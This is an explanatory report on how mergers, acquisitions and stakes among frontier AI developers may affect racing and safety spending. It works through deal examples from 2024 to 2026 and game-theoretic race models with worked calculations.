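# Consolidation among AI developers and its effects on racing and safety investment

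## How AI developers combine, and why it might matter for safety

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence models that are at or near the most capable level of the day. They compete for customers, researchers and compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Sometimes they combine instead. Two developers may merge, or a larger company may buy a start-up or hire only the people it wants and leave the start-up in place. Consolidation means any deal or order that puts the compute, researchers or decisions of separate developers under one control.

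Such deals matter for safety because they can affect racing, in which developers move faster than they would if they could rely on rivals to slow down too. A developer that stops for three months to test a model may give a competitor three months to catch up or pull ahead, so it may test less. Having fewer competitors might ease this pressure. But a merged developer also has more chips and researchers than either of its parts had, and it might use them to build the next, riskier model sooner. Which effect is larger probably depends on who combines with whom.

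### The forms a deal can take

- In a full merger two companies become one, and the owners of both hold shares in the result. Cohere, a Toronto company that makes models for businesses, and Aleph Alpha of Germany announced terms on 16 September 2026 and expect to close later in the year, according to Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*.
- In an acquisition one company buys another outright. The chip designer AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs, whose models generate three-dimensional environments, for about $8.2 billion in stock, according to gen-ai.news' *AMD is acquiring AI company World Labs* (2026).
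- An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. The AMD deal is the nearest current case: World Labs (2026) announced that its co-founder Fei-Fei Li will become AMD's chief scientist and that its research team will move with her. AMD gets a working product too, though, so the fit is loose. Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, before DeepMind had released any product, fits better.
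- In a reverse acqui-hire a large firm hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology, or takes a minority stake, without buying the company. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, hiring the co-founders and most of the staff alongside a $650 million licensing deal.
- A minority stake with a compute contract moves no staff at all. The investor takes part of the shares and supplies the chips. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, is putting €500 million into Cohere and will provide compute through its own cloud business, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).
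- In a state-directed merger a government orders or presses companies to combine. There seems to be no case yet among companies that train models. The closest parallel is one layer down, among Chinese makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, where Piotech is seeking to buy Wuxi Shangji as Beijing tries to forge national champions, as described by Liu (2026), in *Top China chip toolmakers consolidate to build national champions, defy US curbs*.

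The names given to these deals can be misleading. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* pointed out that the deal is effectively an acquisition, because Cohere's shareholders will hold about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The effect on racing depends on who controls the chips and directs the staff afterwards, and a reverse acqui-hire can change that as thoroughly as a purchase can.

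This is also why counts of acquisitions are hard to use. In *Acquiring AI Companies*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl (2024) counted 4,586 AI deals with an American buyer or target between 2014 and 2023. The yearly number rose from 247 to a peak of 871 in 2021 and then fell to 523. (The brief's executive summary gives slightly lower figures, 4,354 deals in all, with the same trend.) Most of these deals don't involve frontier AI. AI companies bought companies outside AI in 2,576 of them and other AI companies in only 546, or 12%. The 2,010 purchases of AI companies were spread across 1,446 buyers, 82% of whom made only one.

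Even the 546 is a rough number. The classification treats Uber as an AI company but uses a purchase by Apple, the most frequent buyer with 30, as its example of a non-AI company buying an AI one. The dataset also excludes deals for only part of a company, so it misses the January 2023 deal in which Microsoft gave OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, $10 billion in cash and cloud credits for an exclusive licence to its models and a large share of its profits. Corrigan and colleagues observe that this gave Microsoft many of the benefits of ownership without triggering a merger review, in which a competition authority can clear a deal, impose conditions or seek to block it. Such influence can fade, however. By October 2026 OpenAI was bringing its models to Google's cloud as well, according to *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

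In the same count, the AI companies bought by Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 7.4 years for other buyers. The difference could reflect killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a potential rival to end its competing project, or the big firms may spot promising start-ups earlier. The data do not include buyers' motives, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

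### Why training costs favour few developers

Like some other industries, AI development is expensive to enter, but production is cheap afterwards. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide a developer's costs into a very large fixed cost for the initial training of a general model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer it produces. If training costs *F*, each use costs *c*, and customers make *Q* uses, the average cost of a use is *F*/*Q* + *c*, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

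*F* grows faster in AI than in other industries. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a finding that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown by a factor of about 3.09 a year for fifteen years. At that rate, the compute to train a single model would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, and it excludes the trial runs that come before the final one.

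A crude calculation shows how rising training costs can reduce the number of developers. Suppose the market yields a yearly surplus *G* after running costs, the developers share it equally, and each must spend *F* a year to stay at the frontier. Then at most *G*/*F* of them can break even. If the surplus initially supports ten developers and doubles every year while training costs grow 3.09-fold, it can support only six after one year and four after two. If the surplus grows faster than training costs, the number rises instead. Korinek and Vipra expect both the surplus and training costs to grow, but do not say which effect will prove stronger. They do suggest that developers' awareness of rising training costs played an important part in the deals that absorbed Inflection and two similar start-ups, Adept and Character.AI, in 2024.

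The calculation is too favorable to developers because it assumes that they earn a surplus. In late 2024, the leading developers charged prices that barely covered the cost of running their models, which left almost nothing to pay for training. Investors made up the difference, partly in the hope of backing the last company to survive. Merging is one way to close this gap, since two developers that merge need only one training run instead of two.

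Researchers are the other asset worth pooling. Korinek and Vipra describe access to chips as a recruiting tool, because people who can build frontier models want to work where they have the chips to do it, and they work better alongside others like them. Training a new specialist takes years, so an entrant has to pay a premium to hire staff away from the leaders. Good researchers also find ways to train models with less compute, which makes them even more valuable as training costs rise.

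An AI developer can keep the chips it buys, but its researchers can leave. Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for a new company founded with other former senior Google employees, according to press reports gathered in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. A deal that brings researchers together may therefore remove a rival only until some of them resign and find their own investors.

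### The field in late 2026

No two of the leading developers have merged. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field and remain under separate control. TMTPost's August 2026 survey, *四位掌权者，四种命运*, counts Elon Musk's xAI as a fourth American giant. Meta, several Chinese developers, Mistral in France and Cohere rank behind them.

The leading AI developers have been moving towards cooperation rather than merger. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with its competitors Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The three companies want to launch a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Each company would continue to train its own models.

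Some mergers have involved this group without taking a competitor out of the race. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was not a rival developer. Parekh reports that Musk has since said SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla have formed committees to discuss a further merger, but that would not join two frontier developers either. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its in-house laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, but it already owned both.

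That leaves Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which were separate AI companies. But Aleph Alpha had already given up developing large language models, as Mukherjee and Pasquini reported in April 2026, and its 2023 revenue was under €1 million. So the clearest merger of two developers on record does not change the number of companies training large models.

Meanwhile, developers have kept raising money. Soltys notes that Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion. For now, investors seem willing to fund more developers than a strict reading of the cost figures would support.

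### Four channels from a deal to safety

A deal between AI developers can change how quickly and how safely they build AI in four ways. It can leave fewer rivals, give each remaining developer more resources, change the gap between leader and follower, and make one company bear more of the losses from a disaster.

The most familiar argument is that when AI developers combine, each remaining company has one fewer competitor to fear. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, describes the underlying problem as one of collective action. If finishing first brings greater rewards than finishing second, a company can trim its testing to go faster, which improves its own expected place and worsens everybody else's. The others then trim theirs, and they all end up in roughly the order they started in, with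 more dangerous systems than any of them wanted. The argument requires a real advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants sometimes do better. They also note that a company able to keep out all future competitors would lose some, though not all, of its market incentive to be safe. Presumably this is because its customers would have nowhere else to go.

Combining can also give developers more resources. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told journalists that the merger "enables us to grow faster", and World Labs gave scale and closeness to the hardware as its reasons for joining AMD. Given the cost structure, they are probably right that combining helps them grow, though executives routinely say this about their deals. Developers can use pooled compute to train a larger model or to do more safety testing, and nothing in the deal itself determines which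 they will do.

Which companies merge matters most for the gap between the leader and its rivals. Askell and colleagues point out that the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to give up safety for speed. If the leader buys the runner-up, the gap to the next company widens and the leader can take more time. If two followers merge and start to catch up, the gap narrows and the leader has to hurry. But a leader that is far ahead may still move fast. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal models uses them to build the next ones faster, so its lead keeps growing.

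A merger could also make developers bear more of the losses from a disaster they cause. Many of the victims of a serious AI failure would be neither the developer nor its customers, and a company that will not have to compensate them has too little reason to protect them. Some of the damage would fall on other developers, through lost public trust or emergency regulation, and a merged company would count the losses of both original companies as its own. But Askell and colleagues add that no company can lose more than it is able to pay. If two developers were worth $100 billion each and an accident did $1 trillion of harm, either one alone could lose at most a tenth of the total. Together they could lose a fifth, which is an improvement, but others would still bear $800 billion of the harm.

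These channels can have opposing effects. If the leader buys its closest rival, it has one fewer rival, a longer lead and more to lose, all of which favour caution, but its doubled compute favours speed. If the second and third companies merge instead, there is also one fewer rival and the merged company has more to lose, but its extra compute goes towards closing the gap, and the leader may respond by cutting its tests. Counting only the remaining companies would miss the difference between the two deals.

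"Better for safety" can mean two things, which is a further reason to be careful. It can refer to the effect on the pace of the frontier, which is how quickly the most capable model gives way to a more capable one, or to the effect on safety investment, which is the money, staff, compute and testing time a developer gives to making its models less likely to cause harm. A merger can easily increase safety investment while also speeding up the frontier. Suppose two developers have 100 units of compute each, and each uses 90 to make models more capable and 10 for safety. If they merge and the new company uses 170 for capability and 30 for safety, safety investment rises by half, from 20 units to 30, and the share of compute going to capability falls from 90% to 85%. But the largest single research effort grows from 90 units to 170, and if the merged company puts all 170 into one model, the frontier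 will probably move faster than before.

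## Models of how the number of developers affects speed and safety

Whether the merged developer in that example would put 170 units into capability depends partly on what its remaining rivals do. Game theorists model this by specifying what each developer wants and what it can choose, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. In most such models of AI development, more competitors mean more danger. Whether this implies that mergers reduce danger depends heavily on what happens to a competitor's talent and chips when it stops competing, and the models differ on this.

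### A race in which the lead sets the safety level

The usual starting point is a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

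A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. In a disaster every team gets 0. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at *e* = 0.4 a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. If the winner takes the whole market and the losers care only about profit, *e* is 1 even if the teams like each other.

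Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

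This makes it easy to compare mergers. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5. A leads B by 0.2, so A's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues do not specify how capable a merged team would be, so the table shows results for a team that is only as capable as the stronger of the two developers and for one that is 0.1 more capable.

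| Who merges | Lead if nothing is gained | Chance of disaster | Lead if 0.1 is gained | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 60% | – | – |
| A and B (leader and runner-up) | 0.4 | 20% | 0.5 | 0% |
| A and C (leader and third) | 0.2 | 60% | 0.3 | 40% |
| B and C (two followers) | 0.2 | 60% | 0.1 | 80% |

Every merger leaves two competitors, but the chance of disaster ranges from 0% to 80%. The 0% is an artefact of the model, which assumes that complete safety is possible and that a developer with a long enough lead can achieve it. The merger of the two followers is the worrying one. If they gain 0.2 from merging, they draw level with A, nobody has a lead, and disaster is certain. If they gain more, they overtake A and have a lead of their own, but disaster becomes less likely than before the merger only if they gain more than 0.4, twice A's original lead. Any gain between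 zero and 0.4 makes disaster more likely.

The result is milder if we consider only the number of teams, not which teams they are. When capabilities are drawn at random, the gap between the best two of *n* teams averages *μ*/(*n* + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is no larger than *e*. If both are 1, the average chance is 83% for five teams, 75% for three and 67% for two. This calculation assumes that no other team inherits the capability of a team that disappears.

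Information also matters. If teams don't know even their own capabilities, each one weighs the expected gain from a small cut in safety, ε, against the expected loss. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The two are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and *e* again set to 1, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%.

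Fewer teams can be more dangerous, however, when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. This effect dominates when capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. At an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. At *μ* = 1, the chance rises with more teams, as it usually does, from 56% with two to 72% with five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that fewer teams are better in most situations, and that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number.

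They also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and this effect may be more powerful. Halving *e* in the example above, from 0.5 to 0.25, doubles A's safety level and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, as much as merging A with B does when nothing is gained. Firms can also reduce enmity without merging. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by all firms to give away part of any enormous profits. If the pledge covers half the prize, and the firms value the causes that receive it as highly as their own winnings, effective enmity halves.

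A minority stake could have a similar effect, though probably only if the runner-up owns part of the leader. The leader's safety level depends on how much the runner-up minds losing, and a runner-up that owns a third of the leader minds less. If the leader instead owned a third of the runner-up, the runner-up would have no new reason to hold back.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax two extreme assumptions of this simple model in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first is that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. They instead make the better performer only more likely to win, and find that the race is usually less dangerous when chance plays a larger role, because cutting corners then does less to improve a team's odds. The second assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's system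 can also do harm, the danger rises, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut the most corners, and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions.

That second change is one reason to favour follower mergers. If a careless follower is dangerous even when it loses, absorbing it into a better-run company removes a hazard, however the merger affects the lead. Emery and colleagues model only two competitors, so they cannot test this.

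### A fixed pool, divided among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Armstrong's teams, by contrast, have capabilities but no budgets. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows arrival.

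They then ask what happens when the same industry-wide pool of resources belongs to more firms. Total speed goes up, and so does conditional doom risk, the probability of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI. Nothing about the pool itself has changed, so the whole effect comes from how firms divide their shares. Suppose two firms with 50 units each spend 60% on speed, and four firms with 25 units each spend 80%. The industry's spending on speed rises from 60 units to 80 and its spending on safety falls from 40 to 20. (These figures are only an illustration.)

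A likely reason is the one-in-*n* effect from Armstrong's race. A firm's own safety work protects the world only if that firm's AGI is the one that arrives, which happens half the time with two equal firms and a tenth of the time with ten. Each firm still gains by getting ahead of the others, so safety spending becomes less worthwhile for each firm as the number of firms grows.

The model has a critical market size. Below this number of firms, a firm expects to be better off if it achieves AGI. Above it, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so dropping out offers no protection and the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how a company's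 leaders can warn sincerely about AI and still spend billions building it.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional doom risk depends on which side of the cutoff the industry is on. Extra resources lower that risk below the cutoff and raise it above. One way to explain this is that when every firm has more resources, somebody will reach AGI soon, which changes what a firm expects if it doesn't win right away. If firms expect to benefit from AGI on average, even counting the cases in which a rival builds it, waiting becomes less bad and they can put more into safety. If they expect to lose on average, waiting becomes worse and they put the extra resources into speed to try to win.

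The same grant of chips could make four developers safer but fourteen more dangerous, though the number at which the effect reverses is uncertain. It is hard to say which side of that threshold today's handful of frontier developers are on. This seriously limits the result's usefulness, because policies on compute would have opposite effects on the two sides.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues limit each of their policy conclusions to "some environments". In those environments, consolidation can improve welfare. Dziuda describes a combination of policies that would limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. Supporting a crowded field before limiting it would add resources where they may do harm.

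A cautious public developer can also improve safety, even though it adds a competitor. A government project could be designed to put safety ahead of speed, which would offer a safer route to AGI and might lead private firms to take more care. A private firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly could have the same effect. In both cases rivals must believe the commitment, and a public project that came under pressure to win would race like any other developer.

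For mergers, the model's most important assumption is that the total pool of resources is fixed, so a merger combines two firms' resources without adding to the total. Real mergers may attract new money or lead investors to fund another developer. Either would offset at least part of the benefit.

### How much danger a developer will accept to save a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race in months and probabilities. The model has *N* identical developers, each with its own compute, which doubles every six months. They pass through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research. It chooses its research share, the fraction it spends on making models more capable, and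 uses the rest to serve customers.

The hazard is the probability per month that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Part of it comes from using a capable model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both parts. In the baseline, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

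Delay therefore lowers risk because labs know more when they reach each level of capability, but it also raises risk because they spend longer at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. *V* depends heavily on how well researchers use the extra time. If safety research produced no knowledge, *V* would be negative and nobody would have a reason to slow down.

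A lab that survives the takeoff has a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. The parameter κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. At the baseline value of 0.075 per month, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Now suppose that one of *N* evenly matched labs considers arriving a month sooner.

1. The hazard from its own frontier rises by *V*. Since each lab accounts for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, the total rises by *V*/*N*. A catastrophe would wipe out the lab's whole stake, so its expected payoff falls by the fraction *V*/*N*.
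2. It gets its money a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, *r*.
3. Its chance of winning the prize, previously 1/*N*, rises by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by Π, and dividing by the lab's stake of Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)Π/(*N*(Π + *NB*)).
4. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains together. Multiplying through by *N* gives *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

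The right-hand side is the hurdle, the least hazard that another month of delay must remove for a lab to accept it. A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff has a hurdle of only *r*, because the joint payoff includes all of the hazard and one of the labs wins the prize whatever the pace.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month and the prize at three times *B*. The monthly hurdle is then 5.0% for two labs (0.5% plus 4.5%), about 8.3% for three (0.75% plus 7.5%), and 10.6% for four (1.0% plus 9.6%). In the baseline, *V* rises with the research share, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

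| | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Four labs are already at the ceiling, with 5% of their compute going to safety, so a fifth lab changes nothing. With a single lab the formula reduces to *r*, so a monopoly would behave like an industry under a common rule. The research share of 0.06% should not be taken literally, because the labs' payoffs leave out what customers pay along the way, and labs therefore appear to lose very little by waiting. If a common rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

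The other figures are also inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as an illustrative scenario. Gan chose κ to produce the 50% research share for three labs. The model's own result is the direction and rough size of the change when the number of labs changes.

Even that result depends on κ, which sets how decisive the contest is. With three labs, halving κ lowers the research share to 8% and the probability of catastrophe to 49%, a slightly better outcome than removing a lab. Doubling κ takes three labs to the 95% ceiling. Emery and colleagues draw much the same lesson, that a race is more dangerous when a small lead counts for more.

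Labs exceed the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each lab counts only its own part of the hazard. If the prize went to a random lab, three labs would use 0.33% of their compute for research and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. Removing the contest would therefore close 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. This figure overstates the contest's importance, because the two forces multiply each other. If labs already counted all the hazard from their own research, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. The average of removing the contest first and removing it second is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, that average drops to 44%. If the starting probability is below about 12%, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed race.

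#### If every lab brings its own danger

The baseline model assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. This isolates the change in incentives, but it isn't very realistic, because three labs training dangerous models presumably create more chances for something to go wrong than two.

Gan therefore also fixes the hazard per lab at one third of the baseline total. The hurdle becomes 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*), or about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. The number of labs now has much less effect on how hard each one races, and going from four labs to three even makes the remaining labs race slightly harder.

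In the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five, but for a different reason. In this version of the model, having one fewer lab reduces risk mostly by removing that lab's own hazard, so most of the benefit is lost if a merged company keeps both research programmes running.

#### One careful lab, or more safety work at all of them

A single lab could slow down without waiting for a merger. Suppose one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% and the others respond as they like. They slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three adopted the same share. Milder restraint does about as well in relative terms:

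| Research share of the careful lab | Its rivals' share | Catastrophe if one lab does it | Catastrophe if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The number of labs affects whether one lab's caution spreads to the others. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down with a cautious lab if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and speed up if it is less. This threshold is 8 times *B* for four labs, 3 times *B* for three and 0 for two. The baseline prize of three times *B* equals the threshold for three labs, so a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With only two labs, each always responds to the other's caution with some of its own. This is an argument for consolidation that the hurdle doesn't capture, though two labs would also respond to each other's haste by speeding up.

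Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, whereas in Gan's model whether rivals slow down depends on the prize and the number of labs.

Raising the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety also lowers the probability of catastrophe, but labs offset part of the gain by doing more research. If all three labs devote 10% of their compute to safety instead of 5%, they increase research from 50% to 58.9%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 67.5%. If they devote 25% to safety, they put the remaining 75% into research, and the probability falls to 53.6%. For this reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets up safety audits but no speed limit, will not slow the race. The extra compute for safety and research comes from serving customers, which labs can cut without losing revenue because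 the model assumes they earn nothing from it.

A fivefold increase in safety spending has about the same effect as removing one of three labs (53.6% and 53%, respectively). Both figures change with the calibration, so the closeness of the match means little, but it does suggest that market structure can matter about as much as a large safety budget.

### A rival that leaves and a rival that is absorbed

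In Gan's model, each lab's compute stays the same when the number of labs changes. Going from three labs to two therefore means that one lab shuts down and its chips go unused, whereas in a merger another company would take over the chips.

An equation in Gan's model can show how much this matters, although Gan does not apply it to mergers. A lab's capability *F* advances at the rate φ(*F*)(*xK*)^ε, where *K* is the lab's compute, *x* is the share used for research and φ(*F*) reflects how much current models help with research. The exponent ε is set at one half to account for diminishing returns, so four times the research compute gives only twice the speed.

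If two labs with compute *K* each merge and the new lab devotes a share *x′* of its compute to research, it advances at the rate φ(*F*)(2*x′K*)^ε. At the same level of capability, this is faster than before if 2*x′* is greater than *x*, so the merged lab moves faster unless it cuts its research share by half or more. This result doesn't depend on ε or φ, which affect only how much faster it moves.

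Halving the research share would be a large cut. The two developers whose merger lowered their capability share from 90% to 85% would have needed a share below 45% to avoid speeding up. If two of Gan's three labs merged and kept their 50% share, the merged lab would finish the takeoff period in 14.4 months instead of 18.

After a smaller purchase, a lab can avoid speeding up with a smaller cut to its research share. A lab that buys a rival with a fifth of its own compute ends up with 1.2 times as much, so it needs to cut its research share by only about a sixth, for example from 60% to just under 50%. Buying a company with hardly any compute barely changes the pace, at least as far as chips are concerned.

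We can roughly estimate whether a merged lab would make such a cut by assigning it the research share that Gan finds for labs in the smaller field. That share is 50% after a merger from four labs to three and 11% after one from three to two. The table shows how long the fastest lab takes to finish the takeoff period.

| | Before | One lab shuts down | Two labs pool their compute |
|---|---|---|---|
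| Four labs become three | 14.6 months | 18 months | 14.4 months |
| Three labs become two | 18 months | 27.7 months | about 23 months |

When four labs become three, pooling cancels the whole benefit of having one fewer competitor, because the merged lab devotes 50% of a double stock to research, slightly more than the 95% of a single stock it replaces. When three become two, the share devoted to research drops to 11%, enough to slow the frontier by five months even with pooling, compared with nearly ten without it. Whether a merger slows the frontier therefore depends on how much racing decreases when a competitor leaves, which depends on the model's calibration.

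These figures assume that a merged lab would choose the same share as one of two equal labs, which it wouldn't. It would have some reason to be more cautious, because it would own two businesses worth *B* and so have more to lose relative to the prize. If its chance of winning stayed at one half, doubling *B* would lower its hurdle from 5.0% to about 3.7% a month. But its rival, which would not have gained any chips, might feel more pressure.

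The effects of other differences are less certain. The equation assumes that two labs' pooled chips work as well together as they would in one lab built that way from the start. Badly matched hardware or quarrelling research teams could prevent this, but two labs that stop duplicating each other's experiments might get more than double the useful research. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. In the model, a merged lab with twice the safety compute therefore learns no faster about safety, which probably makes pooling look worse than it is.

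Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's resources fixed, so each firm has more when there are fewer firms, and they still find that total speed falls. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab has the same resources however many labs there are, so the industry's resources shrink when one leaves. A merger looks more like the first case. But total speed doesn't measure how fast the leading developer moves, and one developer with a large stock of chips may reach a dangerous capability before two smaller ones would.

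Clean exits of the kind Gan models must be rare. When a developer fails, someone usually buys its chips or takes over its chip contracts, and its researchers find other jobs, often with the remaining developers. Even a killer acquisition leaves the buyer with the target's hardware and any staff who stay. Counting such deals, or Microsoft's with Inflection, as exits will overstate how much they slow the race.

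Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, and Gan's labs choose a research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period, so developers in these models cannot react as a merged rival pulls ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows such reactions by letting two firms change speed at any moment.

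## Leads, laggards and monitoring

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can each advance at any speed from zero to the same maximum. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a steady rate *g*, below that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

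### When two rivals can slow down together

A firm that "paces" keeps level with safety research. A firm that races gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability a year. Each extra unit raises the firm's own profit by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion β. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows (1 − *g*)(α − β) faster than if both pace. If the rival will race regardless, racing rather than pacing adds (1 − *g*)α to a firm's profit growth, because its choice doesn't affect the rival's progress.

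The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two figures. Suppose α is 20%, β is 10% and safety research moves at half of full speed. The two figures are then 5% and 10% a year. (The example uses a constant hazard. For a hazard that rises with the gap, the model uses an equivalent constant one.)

| Hazard when ahead of safety research | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
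| 5% to 10% a year | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 10% a year | Both pace |

Below 5%, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither has a reason to hold back. Between 5% and 10%, both would earn more by pacing, but a firm that slows down alone mostly falls behind. Pacing can last in this range if each firm expects the other to respond to a burst of speed by racing forever. Above 10%, a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms gain less by running ahead of it.

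A firm with a lead may slow down and let the follower catch up, after which both pace. Its choice depends on what it expects the follower to do next. In one numerical example, the leader's capability starts at 0.20, level with safety research, and the follower's starts at 0.10. If the follower will pace once it catches up, the leader does better by slowing down. If the follower will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races even though the gain is only 1.5%.

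In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). It promised to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This resembles the leader in Armstrong's race, whose caution ends when its lead does. In the pacing equilibrium, by contrast, both firms start holding back once the lead is gone. If two followers merged and caught up with Anthropic, its promise would lapse, and only an expectation that its rival would also hold back could replace it.

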